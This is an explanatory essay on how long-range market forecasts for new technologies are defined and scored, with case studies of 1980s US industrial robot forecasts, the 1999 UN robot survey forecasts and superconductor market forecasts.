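# How long-range market forecasts for new technologies have fared

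## What a market forecast states and how it can be scored

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) estimates that the market for human-like robots is likely to reach 5 trillion dollars by 2050. Banks, consultancies, trade bodies and governments publish such figures for most new technologies. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, projects that the market for "frontier technologies" such as AI and robotics will grow sixfold to 16.4 trillion dollars by 2033. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is about, and a forecast is long-range if its horizon is ten years or more. Someone who wants to use such a forecast to plan a factory or write an industrial policy has to know what it counts, which assumptions it rests on, and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

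### Three meanings of "market"

Market size is the revenue from selling a defined product or service in a stated region and year. UNCTAD also uses the term to mean sales revenue.

The total addressable market is the revenue a product would earn if every buyer who could use it bought it. It is a ceiling, and a careful analyst does not expect sales to reach it. *Total Addressable Market*, a guide for investors from the bank Credit Suisse (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2015), counts only revenue that a company could earn "while creating shareholder value", which excludes sales at a loss.

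An economic impact estimate is wider still, because it covers the value a technology is said to create for everyone, including savings and free benefits that no company books as revenue. The consulting firm McKinsey once estimated that twelve technologies could deliver up to 33 trillion dollars a year by 2025. Economists at the time expected world output that year to be about 100 trillion dollars. Business Standard's *The $33-trn tech payoff* explains that McKinsey's total included consumer surplus, such as the value of the time people save by finding an answer quickly, which conventional measures of economic output leave out. The 33 trillion therefore does not represent a third of the world economy.

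The three can differ widely. Suppose a company sells a laundry-folding machine for 1,000 dollars in a country where 30 million households have room for one. In 2040 it sells 600,000 machines, and 4 million are in use. Each machine saves its owner 150 hours a year, which an economist values at 20 dollars an hour.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market size in 2040 | 600,000 machines sold × $1,000 | $0.6 billion |
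| Economic impact in 2040 | 4 million machines in use × 150 hours × $20 | $12 billion |
| Total addressable market | 30 million households × $1,000 | $30 billion |

The largest figure is fifty times the smallest, though all three describe the same machine at the same price. The 30 billion dollars is also a one-time total, which households would spend on their first machines. If a machine lasts ten years, then once all those households owned one, they would replace 3 million a year, for 3 billion dollars.

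The 4 million machines are the installed base, the number of units in use at a given date rather than the number sold in a year. Morgan Stanley's figure of more than 1 billion humanoids in 2050 is also an installed base. Calculating yearly sales from an installed base requires knowing how long the product lasts. Once the base has stopped growing, machines that last five years bring in twice the yearly revenue of machines that last ten.

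Even when the meaning of a forecast is settled, the result can vary widely depending on what counts as the market. Mauboussin and Callahan describe a 2014 dispute over the ride-hailing company Uber. Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance, assumed that Uber would win 10 percent of a 100 billion dollar market for taxis and car services. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who had invested in Uber early, assumed that it would also replace other ways of moving people and things. He estimated the market at 450 billion to 1.3 trillion dollars and Uber's share at up to 25 percent. Damodaran's assumptions imply 10 billion dollars of business, and Gurley's imply as much as 325 billion. Both men valued companies by discounting future cash flows. In San Francisco, Gurley noted, Uber's revenue was already several times the 140 million dollars that the whole taxi and car service trade had taken in. Gurley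 had a stake in the answer, but this was a real objection to limiting the market to the existing trade.

Comparing a market forecast with a national economy can also confuse readers, because the two measure different things. UN Geneva's *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* (2025) likens the AI market forecast for 2033 to the economy of Germany. Gross domestic product counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms, whereas market revenue counts sales in full. A market total that includes suppliers can therefore count the same dollar twice, once when a chip maker sells to a data centre and again when the data centre charges its customers.

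### The factors behind a revenue figure

A forecast of market size, however elaborate, comes down to four factors:

Yearly revenue = possible buyers × share who buy in that year × units per buyer × price

For the folding machine this is 30 million × 2 percent × 1 × 1,000 dollars, or 600 million dollars. Mauboussin and Callahan use a similar breakdown and illustrate it with statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Around 2015 some 56 million Americans between 40 and 75 were eligible to consider a statin, and about 25 million took one. A forecaster who counted every eligible person as a customer would have overestimated the number of customers by more than a factor of two, apart from any error in price. Even among patients prescribed a lipid-lowering drug, about half stop taking it within six months, and only about a quarter still take it after five years.

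The revenue forecast multiplies four factors, so their errors multiply too. If each factor is 25 percent too high, a respectable error for any one of them, the forecast is 2.4 times the actual revenue. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecast can also be close to the right total when two of its factors are badly wrong.

A lower price brings in more buyers but less revenue from each. If the folding machine drops from 1,000 dollars to 500 and sales rise by 60 percent, revenue falls by 20 percent. If the price falls by three quarters, sales must quadruple to keep revenue the same. A technology can therefore spread faster than expected while its market, in dollars, stays smaller than forecast. In that case, scoring the forecaster on units and scoring on revenue give opposite results.

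Many published forecasts leave out the four factors. They give a starting figure, a final figure and a compound annual growth rate, which is the constant yearly growth that would lead from one to the other. Small differences in that rate become large over a long horizon. A market of 1 billion dollars today would reach 13.8 billion after ten years at 30 percent annual growth and 20.1 billion at 35 percent, about 1.5 times as much. After 25 years the figures would be 706 billion and 1,813 billion, a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio for any horizon is (1.35 ÷ 1.30) raised to the number of years. Hardly anyone can say whether a young industry will grow by 30 or 35 percent a year for a quarter of a century, so a forecast based on such a rate has at least this much uncertainty, in addition to any error in the starting figure.

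### Scoring a forecast after its date

A matured forecast is one whose target date has passed, so it can be compared with the outcome. The simplest measure is the forecast ratio, which is the forecast figure divided by the actual one. A forecast of 40 billion dollars for a market that reached 10 billion has a ratio of 4. With those figures reversed, the ratio would be 0.25.

Another measure is the error in years, which compares the predicted date with the date the market actually reached the predicted level. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, an audit for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, subtracts the predicted date from the actual one, so a technology expected in 1990 that arrived in 1987 scores minus three. The same error in market size can mean very different errors in years. A forecast of double the actual size is less than three years early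 if the market grows by 30 percent a year, but 14 years early if it grows by 5 percent. A forecast that never comes true has no actual date, so an average of errors in years leaves out the worst failures.

The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true within a stated tolerance, and it depends heavily on that tolerance. Of five forecasts with ratios of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 and 4, two are hits if the tolerance is 25 percent of the outcome, and four are hits if it is a factor of two. Mullins sets the tolerance in time, at 30 percent of the horizon on either side, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The rule is sensible, but it gives a thirty-year forecast a window of nine years each way, so equal hit rates at ten and thirty years do not mean equal precision.

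A hit rate also means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written at the same foundation, points out that anyone can get hits by predicting the obvious, and that past long-range exercises seldom allow a comparison with a naive method such as extending the existing trend. They seldom include probabilities either, so a reader cannot tell a firm expectation from a guess.

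The ratio of forecast to outcome must be put on a logarithmic scale if overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are to count equally. Morley, Brito and Welling work through this problem for space weather models in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*. A prediction of 1,000 against an outcome of 500 has an error of 100 percent, while a prediction of 500 against an outcome of 1,000 has an error of 50 percent, though both are off by a factor of two. If a quantity cannot be negative, a forecast of it can be at most 100 percent too low but can be too high by any percentage. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that a business that picks its forecasting method by the average percentage error, the most widely used measure, will systematically pick methods whose predictions are too low.

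Taking the logarithm of the ratio removes this bias. In base 2, a forecast of double the actual value scores +1 and a forecast of half the actual value scores −1. Averaging the raw ratios misleads in a similar way. Ratios of 4 and 0.25 average about 2.1, which suggests a tendency to forecast too high, but their logarithms average zero.

Zero here means that the forecasters lean neither way, though each of them missed by a factor of four. Measuring both the lean and the size of the miss therefore takes two summaries, the typical signed logarithm and the typical logarithm without its sign. Morley and colleagues use medians for both because a single wild forecast can dominate a mean. In practice, the two summaries can differ greatly. Mauboussin and Callahan report a McKinsey study of more than 1,700 forecasts that brokerage analysts made of the peak sales of 260 drugs. The median signed error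 was 4 percent, yet almost two thirds of the forecasts missed by 40 percent or more.

A logarithmic scale treats a forecast that is four times too high the same as one that is four times too low, but which error costs more depends on the company. A company that builds four times the capacity it needs loses money it has already spent, while one that builds a quarter of what it needs loses sales to competitors.

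The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast does not strictly need to be accurate, and that it succeeds if it leads to better decisions than its users would have made without it. That is a fair defence of a scenario or a warning, but a weaker one of a dollar figure that investors use to decide how much to build. The Council also concedes that judging whether a decision was good requires hindsight, as judging accuracy does.

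### Who measures the outcome

All of these measures need a clear forecast and a trustworthy outcome. Often one of the two is missing.

Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A market forecast contains a number, but that number is only as precise as the definition of the product. If a forecast for "robots" does not specify whether robotic vacuum cleaners count, two honest scorers can arrive at different ratios. A forecast may also leave unclear whether it uses dollars of the year it was made or of the target year. At 2.5 percent annual inflation, prices rise by a factor of almost 1.9 over 25 years, so such a forecast can be off by that much even if nobody made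 a mistake.

The outcome can be just as hard to determine. Mullins worked with forecasts from government bodies, the UN and research organisations, many on subjects with good public statistics, such as population. Of 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, her team could verify 435. The team had to rely on a single source for about 15 percent of those, and 41 percent required at least a moderate amount of interpretation. Some forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

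The market for a new product is harder to measure than a population. The usual way to measure a market is to add up the sales of all the companies in it. A University of Waterloo guide to market sizing recommends this for mature markets, where sales data are easy to find, but data on young markets are often harder to get. *Measuring the Internet of Things*, an OECD paper, reports that the Internet of Things (everyday devices and machines with a network connection) has no official international definition and that national surveys differ. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, tried to measure the digital economy but could not measure this part of it. The OECD explains that one difficulty is deciding how much of a connected device's value is "digital".

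Some private firms sell both forecasts and the counts used to score them. IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2023* (2023) counts 14.3 billion active connections in 2022 and forecasts more than 29 billion by 2027. The obvious figure to compare with that forecast will be the firm's own count for 2027. A firm may have good reasons to revise its definition, but adding a class of devices that barely existed when it made the forecast will bring the count closer to a forecast that was too high. Outsiders may have no independent series to check against. The National Research Council warns forecasters to expect bias in data from anyone with an interest in how others interpret them, and a firm that sells both the forecast and the count has such an interest.

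Figures from official publishers are not always an independent check on market research. UNCTAD credits its estimates of the size of frontier technology markets to "various online market research reports". Readers could easily mistake these figures for the UN's own measurements.

A forecast for 2050 cannot be scored yet, but one can use the record of similar forecasts that have matured as a starting estimate of its accuracy. Those forecasts are its reference class. Mauboussin and Callahan cite research showing that using a reference class generally improves accuracy, and add that no reference class is perfect. For a household robot, one could choose forecasts for industrial robots, dishwashers or smartphones, and get three different estimates. A reference class can also include only forecasts with a definable product and a countable outcome. This excludes the vaguest forecasts, and nobody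 knows whether they did better or worse.

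## The robot forecasts of the 1980s and what followed

In the early 1980s many American manufacturers and investors expected robots to transform the country's factories within ten years. These robots were mechanical arms, usually fixed in one place, that repeated programmed movements such as welding a car body or loading a press. Several forecasters published figures for 1990, which are easier to check than most forecasts of new technologies because the industry had agreed on a definition of a robot and its trade association counted the machines in use.

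Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, collected these forecasts for the Upjohn Institute, a non-profit employment research centre in Michigan, to correct what they were reading in the press. *Newsweek* had printed an estimate that 800,000 Americans would be building robots by 1990, more than the whole motor vehicle industry then employed. The estimate was about 600 times too high. The surviving American robot makers employed 1,345 people in 1989, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. Robot manufacturers told Hunt and Hunt that they deplored such predictions. The industry's own forecasts were far lower, but still two to four times too high.

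### Who made the forecasts

American factories had about 4,700 robots at the end of 1981. Hunt and Hunt list five forecasts of how many there would be in 1990.

| Forecaster | Robots in use, 1990 | Robots sold in 1990 | Sales in 1990 (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 40,000 | not given |
| University of Michigan panel | 150,000 | 33,333 | over $2 billion |
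| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 31,350 | over $2 billion |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 21,575 | $1.9 billion |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | not given | not given |

Engelberger published his ten-year forecast in 1980. The others date from 1981 and 1982, so their horizons are slightly too short to count as long-range.

Engelberger was president of Unimation, the largest American robot manufacturer, and was predicting sales of his own product. Conigliaro was an investment analyst who wrote a robotics newsletter for a brokerage, which earned money when its clients invested. Her firm also compiled the sales figures the industry relied on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. Aron worked for the American arm of a Japanese brokerage and specialised in Japan's robot industry. The Robot Institute was the trade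 association of companies that made and used robots. Its forecast was the lowest of the five, although it had as much reason as anyone to encourage high expectations.

The University of Michigan ran its panel with the Society of Manufacturing Engineers, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions independently over several rounds until their answers converge. Between 36 and 60 people took part, and as many as 90 percent of them worked for companies that used robots. The figures come from an interim report, written before the answers had converged as far as the method requires.

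Hunt and Hunt also broke down the panel's 2 billion dollars into about 1 billion for robots and 933 million for the other equipment in the systems that contained them. Anyone who read the whole sum as revenue from robots would have roughly doubled the predicted robot market, apart from any error in the prediction itself.

The five forecasts roughly agree, but they were not independent. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, held a workshop on robots in 1981. OTA's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* includes a paper by Aron, commissioned as background. OTA's list of participants includes Aron, Conigliaro, Engelberger and a representative of the Robot Institute. They knew each other's work, and they all started from the same base of a few thousand machines.

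They also knew the largest customer's plans. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 in 1990, including 5,000 for assembly work, where it then had 17. It planned to add nearly two thirds of the 14,000 after 1985. The second-largest robot user among the car makers expected to have 7,000 by 1990, according to Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a study for the US International Trade Commission.

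Hunt and Hunt thought the other forecasts somewhat high and gave their own range of 50,000 to 100,000. They were "reasonably confident" that the total would not exceed 100,000, and it stayed below 50,000.

### How far off they were

In 1991 the United States had 37,000 industrial robots, according to an Associated Press report, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*. Dividing the forecasts by that count gives these ratios:

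| Forecast | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|
| Engelberger; Michigan panel | 4.1 |
| Conigliaro | 3.3 |
| Aron | 2.6 |
| Robot Institute | 2.0–2.7 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 1.4–2.7 |

The count is from a year after the forecasts' target date, which if anything flatters them.

The forecasts of yearly sales were further off. The Commerce Department put American manufacturers' shipments in 1989 at no more than 150.6 million dollars and imports at 181.4 million, or 332 million together. In 1990 customers placed a record 517.4 million dollars of orders with US companies. A forecast of 2 billion dollars is 3.9 times that amount. The forecast was in 1980 dollars, and consumer prices rose by almost 60 percent over the decade, so the ratio is about 6 after adjusting for inflation.

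These dollar ratios are rough because estimates of the market's size differ even in hindsight. For 1985, the Commerce Department counted shipments of 276 million dollars. *Robots* (1987), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the trade association's figure as 443 million, while Tech Monitor gives it as 483 million. The association's president, Eric Mittelstadt, spoke of about 600 million, according to Tech Monitor. The highest of these figures is more than twice the lowest. Counts of robots for the same year differ by less than a quarter, from 5,466 to 6,748, so they are a better test of the forecasts.

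Halfway through the decade, the sales forecasts looked very accurate. Conigliaro estimated that 2,100 robots were sold in 1981, and sales had to grow about 35 percent a year to reach her forecast of 31,350 in 1990. The table compares steady growth of 35 percent a year with the trade association's shipment figures, as reported by the Chicago Fed. The last row multiplies the Commerce Department's count of 1,236 orders in the third quarter of 1990 by four to give an annual figure.

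| Year | Steady growth of 35% | Robots shipped or ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 3,800 | 3,060 |
| 1984 | 5,200 | 5,137 |
| 1985 | 7,000 | 6,209 |
| 1986 | 9,400 | 6,219 |
| 1990 | 31,350 | about 4,900 |

The forecast was almost exactly right for 1984 but more than six times too high for 1990. The number of robots in use held up better than sales did because factories kept the robots they had bought in the good years.

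Manufacturers had expanded in response to the forecasts well before the slump. Hogge and Cutchin found that American plants' capacity grew from 1,264 robots a year in 1979 to 6,827 in 1983, in anticipation of a surge in demand "which never materialized". In 1983 the plants ran at 48 percent of capacity, and producers expected losses equal to 49 percent of sales. The same producers projected that American output would rise from 3,400 robots in 1984 to 22,000 in 1988, about 60 percent a year.

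Forecasts of yearly robot sales missed by more years than forecasts of the number of robots in operation. Engelberger and the Michigan panel expected 150,000 robots in operation in 1990. The trade magazine Assembly gives the association's estimate of about 158,000 at the end of 2005, so the forecast was about 15 years early. North American manufacturers ordered 18,228 robots in 2005, for 1.16 billion dollars. Even Aron, the most cautious of the sales forecasters, had expected more robots than that to be sold in the United States alone in 1990.

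### What the growth of computers would have suggested

Hunt and Hunt had the material for a better forecast in their own first chapter. To put robots in perspective, they listed the number of digital computers in use in the United States each year from 1961 to 1979. Computer shipments first passed 2,000 a year in 1961, a level that American robot sales had just reached when Hunt and Hunt wrote. The number of computers in use then grew from 7,600 to 491,400, about 25 percent a year. Hunt and Hunt called computers the most significant recent innovation of their kind and noted that some people were implying "vastly higher growth rates" for robots.

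Applying the computers' growth rate to the 4,700 robots in use at the end of 1981 gives

4,700 × 1.25⁹ ≈ 35,000 robots at the end of 1990

The forecast ratio is 0.95, which is closer than any of the five forecasts or either end of Hunt and Hunt's own range. Starting instead from their estimate of about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 gives about 42,000, which is still closer.

Hunt and Hunt did not make this calculation. They estimated the number of robots for each task in each industry, using interviews and the car makers' announced plans, and added up the results. They stressed that their range did not depend on the existing stock or on any assumed growth rate. They listed good reasons for caution, including a shortage of engineers, the cost of installation and the reluctance of small firms. But they used these reasons only to set their forecast somewhat below the others, which were far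 too high, and they did not use the computer figures in their total.

This is one case, and hindsight makes the choice of computers look more obvious than it was. Other growth rates were available in 1983. Hunt and Hunt printed a second table, for numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions. They considered these the closest relatives of robots. Hogge and Cutchin give the number of robots in Japan and in the United States from 1978 onwards. Starting each calculation from the same 4,700 robots gives these results:

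| Growth rate taken from | Rate per year | Robots at end of 1990 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine tools, 1965–81 | 15% | 16,500 | 0.45 |
| US robots, 1978–81 | 18% | 21,500 | 0.58 |
| US computers, 1961–79 | 25% | 35,000 | 0.95 |
| Japanese robots, 1978–81 | 29% | 46,500 | 1.3 |

A forecaster who chose the technology most like robots would have used the rate for machine tools, and the resulting forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.2, a slightly larger error than that of the low end of the Robot Institute's forecast. Using any of the other three rates would have been more accurate than every forecast on the list. All four rates give totals well below what the industry expected, so a forecaster who looked at any of them had reason to ask why robots should spread so much faster.

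The computer calculation was also wrong for most of the decade. Adding the association's shipments for 1983 to 1986 to the 7,000 robots in use at the end of 1982 gives about 27,600, ignoring scrapped machines and foreign trade. For the end of 1986, the computers' growth rate gives only 14,300, while the optimists' steady sales growth of 35 percent gives about 33,000, which is closer. The computer figure was right in 1990 because a boom and a slump happened to average about 26 percent growth a year.

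### Why demand stalled

Hogge and Cutchin estimated that car makers accounted for 50 to 60 percent of the robots in American factories, and Tech Monitor reported that General Motors alone accounted for 40 percent of the market. GMF Robotics, the country's largest robot supplier, was a joint venture between General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, and it received 70 percent of its orders from General Motors in the mid-1980s. When car sales slowed and car makers ran short of cash, GMF lost $90 million in orders, and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987. The trade association reported that industry sales fell from 6,748 robots in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986, and it feared another 30 percent drop in 1987. Jeff Burnstein, who had joined the association in 1983, recalled in IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* (2017) that the cancelled orders led to a series of stories about failure.

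Hunt and Hunt cite a warning in a 1981 government report that the slump in car sales had weakened the manufacturers so much that they might have to postpone investments such as robots. They still let the announced plans guide their estimate for the car industry. General Motors could cancel its purchasing plan at little cost, so the plan was weaker evidence than it seemed, even though it came from the buyer. All the forecasts that relied on it depended on the same decision.

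Besides requiring cash, the plans assumed that robots would learn to assemble things. Most robots in 1982 could neither see nor feel, so they failed if a part was slightly out of place. They were suited to welding and painting because a car body arrives in the same position every time. Assembly requires fitting together many parts that vary a little, and Hunt and Hunt reported that robots could not yet do most of it consistently at a reasonable cost. The trade press implied that engineers would soon solve the problem. General Motors expected to install three quarters of its assembly robots after 1985, so its plan depended on machines that nobody had yet made reliable.

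American manufacturers tried to close this gap with more sophisticated robots. According to the Chicago Fed, many of these were too complex and expensive and needed frequent maintenance. It argues that researchers put too much effort into imitating human workers instead of finding uses for simpler machines. Some in the industry blamed customers for being too conservative. The Commerce Department mostly sided with the customers, finding that early American robots were often too complicated and that manufacturers expected unrealistic productivity gains from them.

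Cheaper robots would have reduced the cost of automation only modestly, because the robot itself made up less than half the cost of an installation. Hunt and Hunt reproduce a consultant's estimate for a single robot that loads and unloads a machine. The robot cost $55,000, and the complete installation cost $125,000, including conveyors, safety rails, training and lost production during start-up. In a welding line with twelve robots, the robots made up 34 percent of the cost, so halving their price would have made the line only 17 percent cheaper. Companies generally wanted to recover such an investment within two or three years.

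A robot also had to cost less than the workers it replaced. Manufacturers in Japan, Sweden and West Germany bought robots because workers were scarce. The Commerce Department notes that American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. Forecasters who asked which tasks a robot could perform were therefore estimating something close to a total addressable market, and robots were the cheaper choice for far fewer of those tasks.

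Imports hurt American robot makers badly, but they do not explain why factories had so few robots. Between 1984 and 1989, domestic shipments fell by 33 percent and imports more than doubled, but the combined total rose only from 314 million dollars to 332 million. This matters when scoring forecasts, because a forecast of American production and a forecast of robots in American factories can fail for different reasons.

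Comparisons with Japan added to the confusion. The Japanese industry association counted hand-operated manipulators and machines that repeat one fixed sequence as robots, while the American definition required a robot to be reprogrammable and able to perform a variety of tasks. Anyone who compared the published totals would have thought the United States was further behind than it was, and perhaps expected it to do more catching up. Even by the American definition, Japan had 31,900 robots in 1982, compared with about 7,200 in the United States.

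### The United Nations forecasts of 1999

By the late 1990s the industry had a longer sales record, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics published a yearly survey, *World Robotics*, with counts and forecasts. Most of the forecasts in the 1999 edition, summarised in *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), extended only three years ahead. The two organisations had just lowered their forecasts because of the economic crisis in Asia. The results for 2002 appear in *World Robotics 2003* (2004).

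| Industrial robots, 2002 | Forecast in 1999 | Later count | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 97,000 | 68,600 | 1.4 |
| Sold outside Japan | 54,000 | 43,200 | 1.25 |
| Sold in the United States | 15,600 | just under 10,000 | 1.6 |
| In use worldwide | 800,000 | at least 770,000 | at most 1.04 |

The forecast of 800,000 robots in use looks very accurate largely because 720,000 were already running when the forecasters made it. They predicted an increase of 80,000, which is 1.6 times the increase of about 50,000 that the later count implies.

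The worldwide sales figures are not fully comparable because the Japanese data excluded almost all single-purpose robots from 2001. Reported world sales fell by about 21,000 between 2000 and 2001, and Japan accounted for some 18,500 of that drop. The totals do not show how much of the drop came from weaker demand and how much from the narrower definition. Excluding Japan avoids the problem and lowers the ratio from 1.4 to 1.25.

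How accurate the forecast looks also depends on the year chosen. Worldwide sales reached almost 99,000 in 2000, more than the survey had forecast for 2002, but a recession followed. If the forecasters had given the same figure for 2000, they would have appeared slightly too cautious.

The forecast for household robots is harder to judge because later editions of the survey imply different counts for 2002. The 1999 survey expected that up to 450,000 robotic vacuum cleaners could be in use by 2002, IndustryWeek's *Industrial Robot Sales Bounce Back From Asian Punch* reported at the time. Manufacturers had not yet brought one to market. The 2003 edition counted more than 50,000 vacuuming and lawn-mowing robots at the end of 2002, which makes the forecast about nine times the actual number. The 2004 edition gave 610,000 for the end of 2003, almost 400,000 of them installed that year, according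 to New Atlas' *U.N. releases World Robotics 2004 survey* (2004). That implies about 210,000 at the end of 2002, four times the earlier count, and makes the forecast only about twice the actual number.

The forecast was also only about a year early, since the number of household robots passed 450,000 during 2003. By then the forecasters had become too cautious. Their 2003 edition predicted a tenfold increase, to roughly half a million, by the end of 2006, but the total passed that level before the end of 2003. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) then gave a higher forecast of more than 4 million additional units between 2004 and 2007. In October 2005, UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) put the number in use at just over 1 million.

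The 1999 survey also looked ten to fifteen years ahead but gave no figures for that period. It suggested that household robots could by then be spreading the way personal computers and mobile phones had, and that they might vacuum, mow the lawn, empty the dishwasher, lay the table and take out the rubbish. By 2014 shops sold robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, but nobody sold a household robot that could empty the dishwasher and lay the table.

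## Other forecasts that came out too high, and why

People who forecast the robot market in the early 1980s overestimated how many factory jobs a robot could do at a profit. Forecasts for other technologies were too high for different reasons. Superconducting wire stayed too expensive for the uses forecasters had in mind. Demand for electricity grew less than planners expected, so utilities stopped ordering reactors. Sales of 3D printers doubled for a couple of years, and analysts assumed they would keep doubling.

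### Superconductors and the price of wire

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. The metals and alloys that industry has used since the 1960s must be cooled with liquid helium to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and helium is expensive and hard to handle. In 1986 scientists discovered ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and soon found some that need only liquid nitrogen, at 77 degrees above absolute zero. Cheaper cooling seemed to open a market for power cables, motors, generators and transformers.

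In 1994 an analyst at a Boston investment firm speculated about a world market of 10 billion dollars by 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *High-Temperature Superconductors Foster New Industry*. Martin Wood, founder of the British magnet maker Oxford Instruments, mentioned the possibility of 60 to 90 billion by 2010 but listed several obstacles in the same interview. The market research firm BCC Research later estimated that all superconducting products, including those made from older materials, would bring in nearly 2 billion dollars in 2010. Wood's figures were 30 to 45 times that amount.

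Conectus, a consortium of European companies, made a more formal forecast in September 1998. It put the world superconductivity market at $2.0 billion in 1997 and estimated that it might reach $45 billion in 2020 (Superconductor Week, *Conectus releases recent market survey for global and European superconductivity markets*, 1998). That would have required growth of 14.5 percent a year for 23 years. BCC Research's *Superconductors* (2020) puts the 2020 market at $5.7 billion, so the forecast ratio is 7.9 and the market actually grew about 4.7 percent a year. If Conectus meant 1998 dollars, the ratio is more than 12. At the actual growth rate, the market would reach $45 billion around 2065.

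The actual size of the market is uncertain. In January 2017 BCC Research estimated it at 3.4 billion dollars for 2016, and that December it published an estimate of 6.1 billion for 2017. Magnets make up almost the whole market, and the firm expected their sales to grow by about 3 percent a year, so most of the jump probably came from a change in what it counted. The firm's 2012 forecast of 3.3 billion for 2017 looks far too low against its later estimate, though the market may have grown much as it expected. Extending the lower 2016 figure at the growth rate BCC Research then predicted gives 4.9 billion for 2020, and the Conectus forecast was 9.2 times that. With either estimate, Conectus was too high by a factor of about eight or nine.

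Conectus expected the new ceramics to create much of the new business, in electric power, transport, industrial processing and communications. Little of that business had appeared by 2017. BCC Research's *Global Market for Superconductors To Reach $8.8B by 2022* (2017) estimates that year's sales at 66.8 million dollars for superconducting electrical equipment and 20.4 million for superconducting electronics, together 1.4 percent of the market. The old business did grow, and Conectus later put sales of medical scanners, which use magnets made of the older alloys, at more than 3 billion euros a year.

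In terms of the four factors, there were possible buyers, since utilities kept replacing cables and transformers, but hardly any of them bought the superconducting kind. The main reason was the price of the wire, which engineers measure in dollars per kiloampere-metre, the cost of enough wire to carry 1,000 amperes over one metre. In the same month as the Conectus forecast, Paul Grant and Thomas Sheahen presented *Cost Projections for High Temperature Superconductors* at a conference on applied superconductivity. They reported that people in the field generally believed the new wire had to sell for about 10 dollars to win much of the power market, and that above 50 dollars it would serve only niches. Superconducting tape on the open market then cost 800 to 1,200 dollars.

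Grant and Sheahen estimated what the leading type of tape, which had ceramic filaments inside silver, would cost to make. A metre of tape that carried 200 amperes contained about 21 grams of silver, worth 3.38 dollars. The silver alone therefore cost 17 dollars per kiloampere-metre, more than the target of 10 dollars. The ceramic raised the cost to 21 dollars, and labour and overheads to about 37. A real cable also carries less current than a laboratory sample, because long lengths contain flaws and because magnetic fields and alternating current reduce its capacity. Allowing for these losses and a profit margin raised the estimate to between 230 and 1,040 dollars. Grant and Sheahen thought this kind of tape was unlikely to reach 10 dollars before 2020.

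A second kind of tape used very little silver, but nobody was yet producing it. One study they cite found that a factory would have to make 18,000 kilometres of it a year to bring the price down to 10 dollars. Conectus later put the output of existing tape plants at 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres a year. *Business models to assure availability of advanced superconductors for the accelerator sector* (Cooley, Amm and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new conductors still cost at least five times as much per metre as niobium-tin, one of the older materials. It also reports that private investment of about 2 billion dollars in compact fusion reactors was driving a tenfold expansion of tape production. If prices fall now, the cause will be fusion, which was not among the main markets Conectus listed in 1998.

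About three years after his warning on costs, Sheahen wrote *Analysis of Future Prices and Markets for High Temperature Superconductors* with Mulholland and McConnell. Their forecast of American sales of motors, transformers, generators and cables made with the new materials depended on costs falling. They started from official projections of electricity use, added replacements for equipment that would wear out, and multiplied by the share of purchases that superconducting devices would win. That share followed an S-shaped curve with four settings: the year sales begin, the speed of adoption, the time until half the market is won, and the share eventually reached. They forecast sales of 379 million dollars in 2017 and 1.8 billion in 2025.

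BCC Research's figure of $66.8 million for 2017 covers the whole world and more kinds of equipment than the forecast did. Even if Americans had bought all of that equipment, the forecast would have been 5.7 times too high, or about 8 times after adjusting for inflation.

Mulholland and colleagues were unusually open about how they reached these numbers. They called the price of wire the most uncertain part of the study and admitted that they had assumed "optimistically" that research would succeed. They also recognised that wire would become cheap only if factories made a lot of it, and that factories would do so only if it was already cheap. They adjusted the adoption curves by hand until the forecast was consistent, without calculating how a delay in lowering the price would hold back production, or the reverse. The forecast therefore described a world in which this problem had already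 been solved. They tested its sensitivity by varying the share of old equipment that utilities would replace, which changed the energy saved in 2020 by about 30 percent. That range is small compared with the forecast's error of at least a factor of 5.7, because that share mattered much less than the price of wire.

Later forecasters kept expecting the breakthrough in about five years. In 2008 BCC Research predicted that sales of superconducting electrical equipment would rise from $20 million to $906 million by 2013. In 2010 it predicted $889 million by 2015, and in 2017 it predicted $1.5 billion by 2022. Sales in 2017 were less than a thirteenth of the firm's forecast for either 2013 or 2015.

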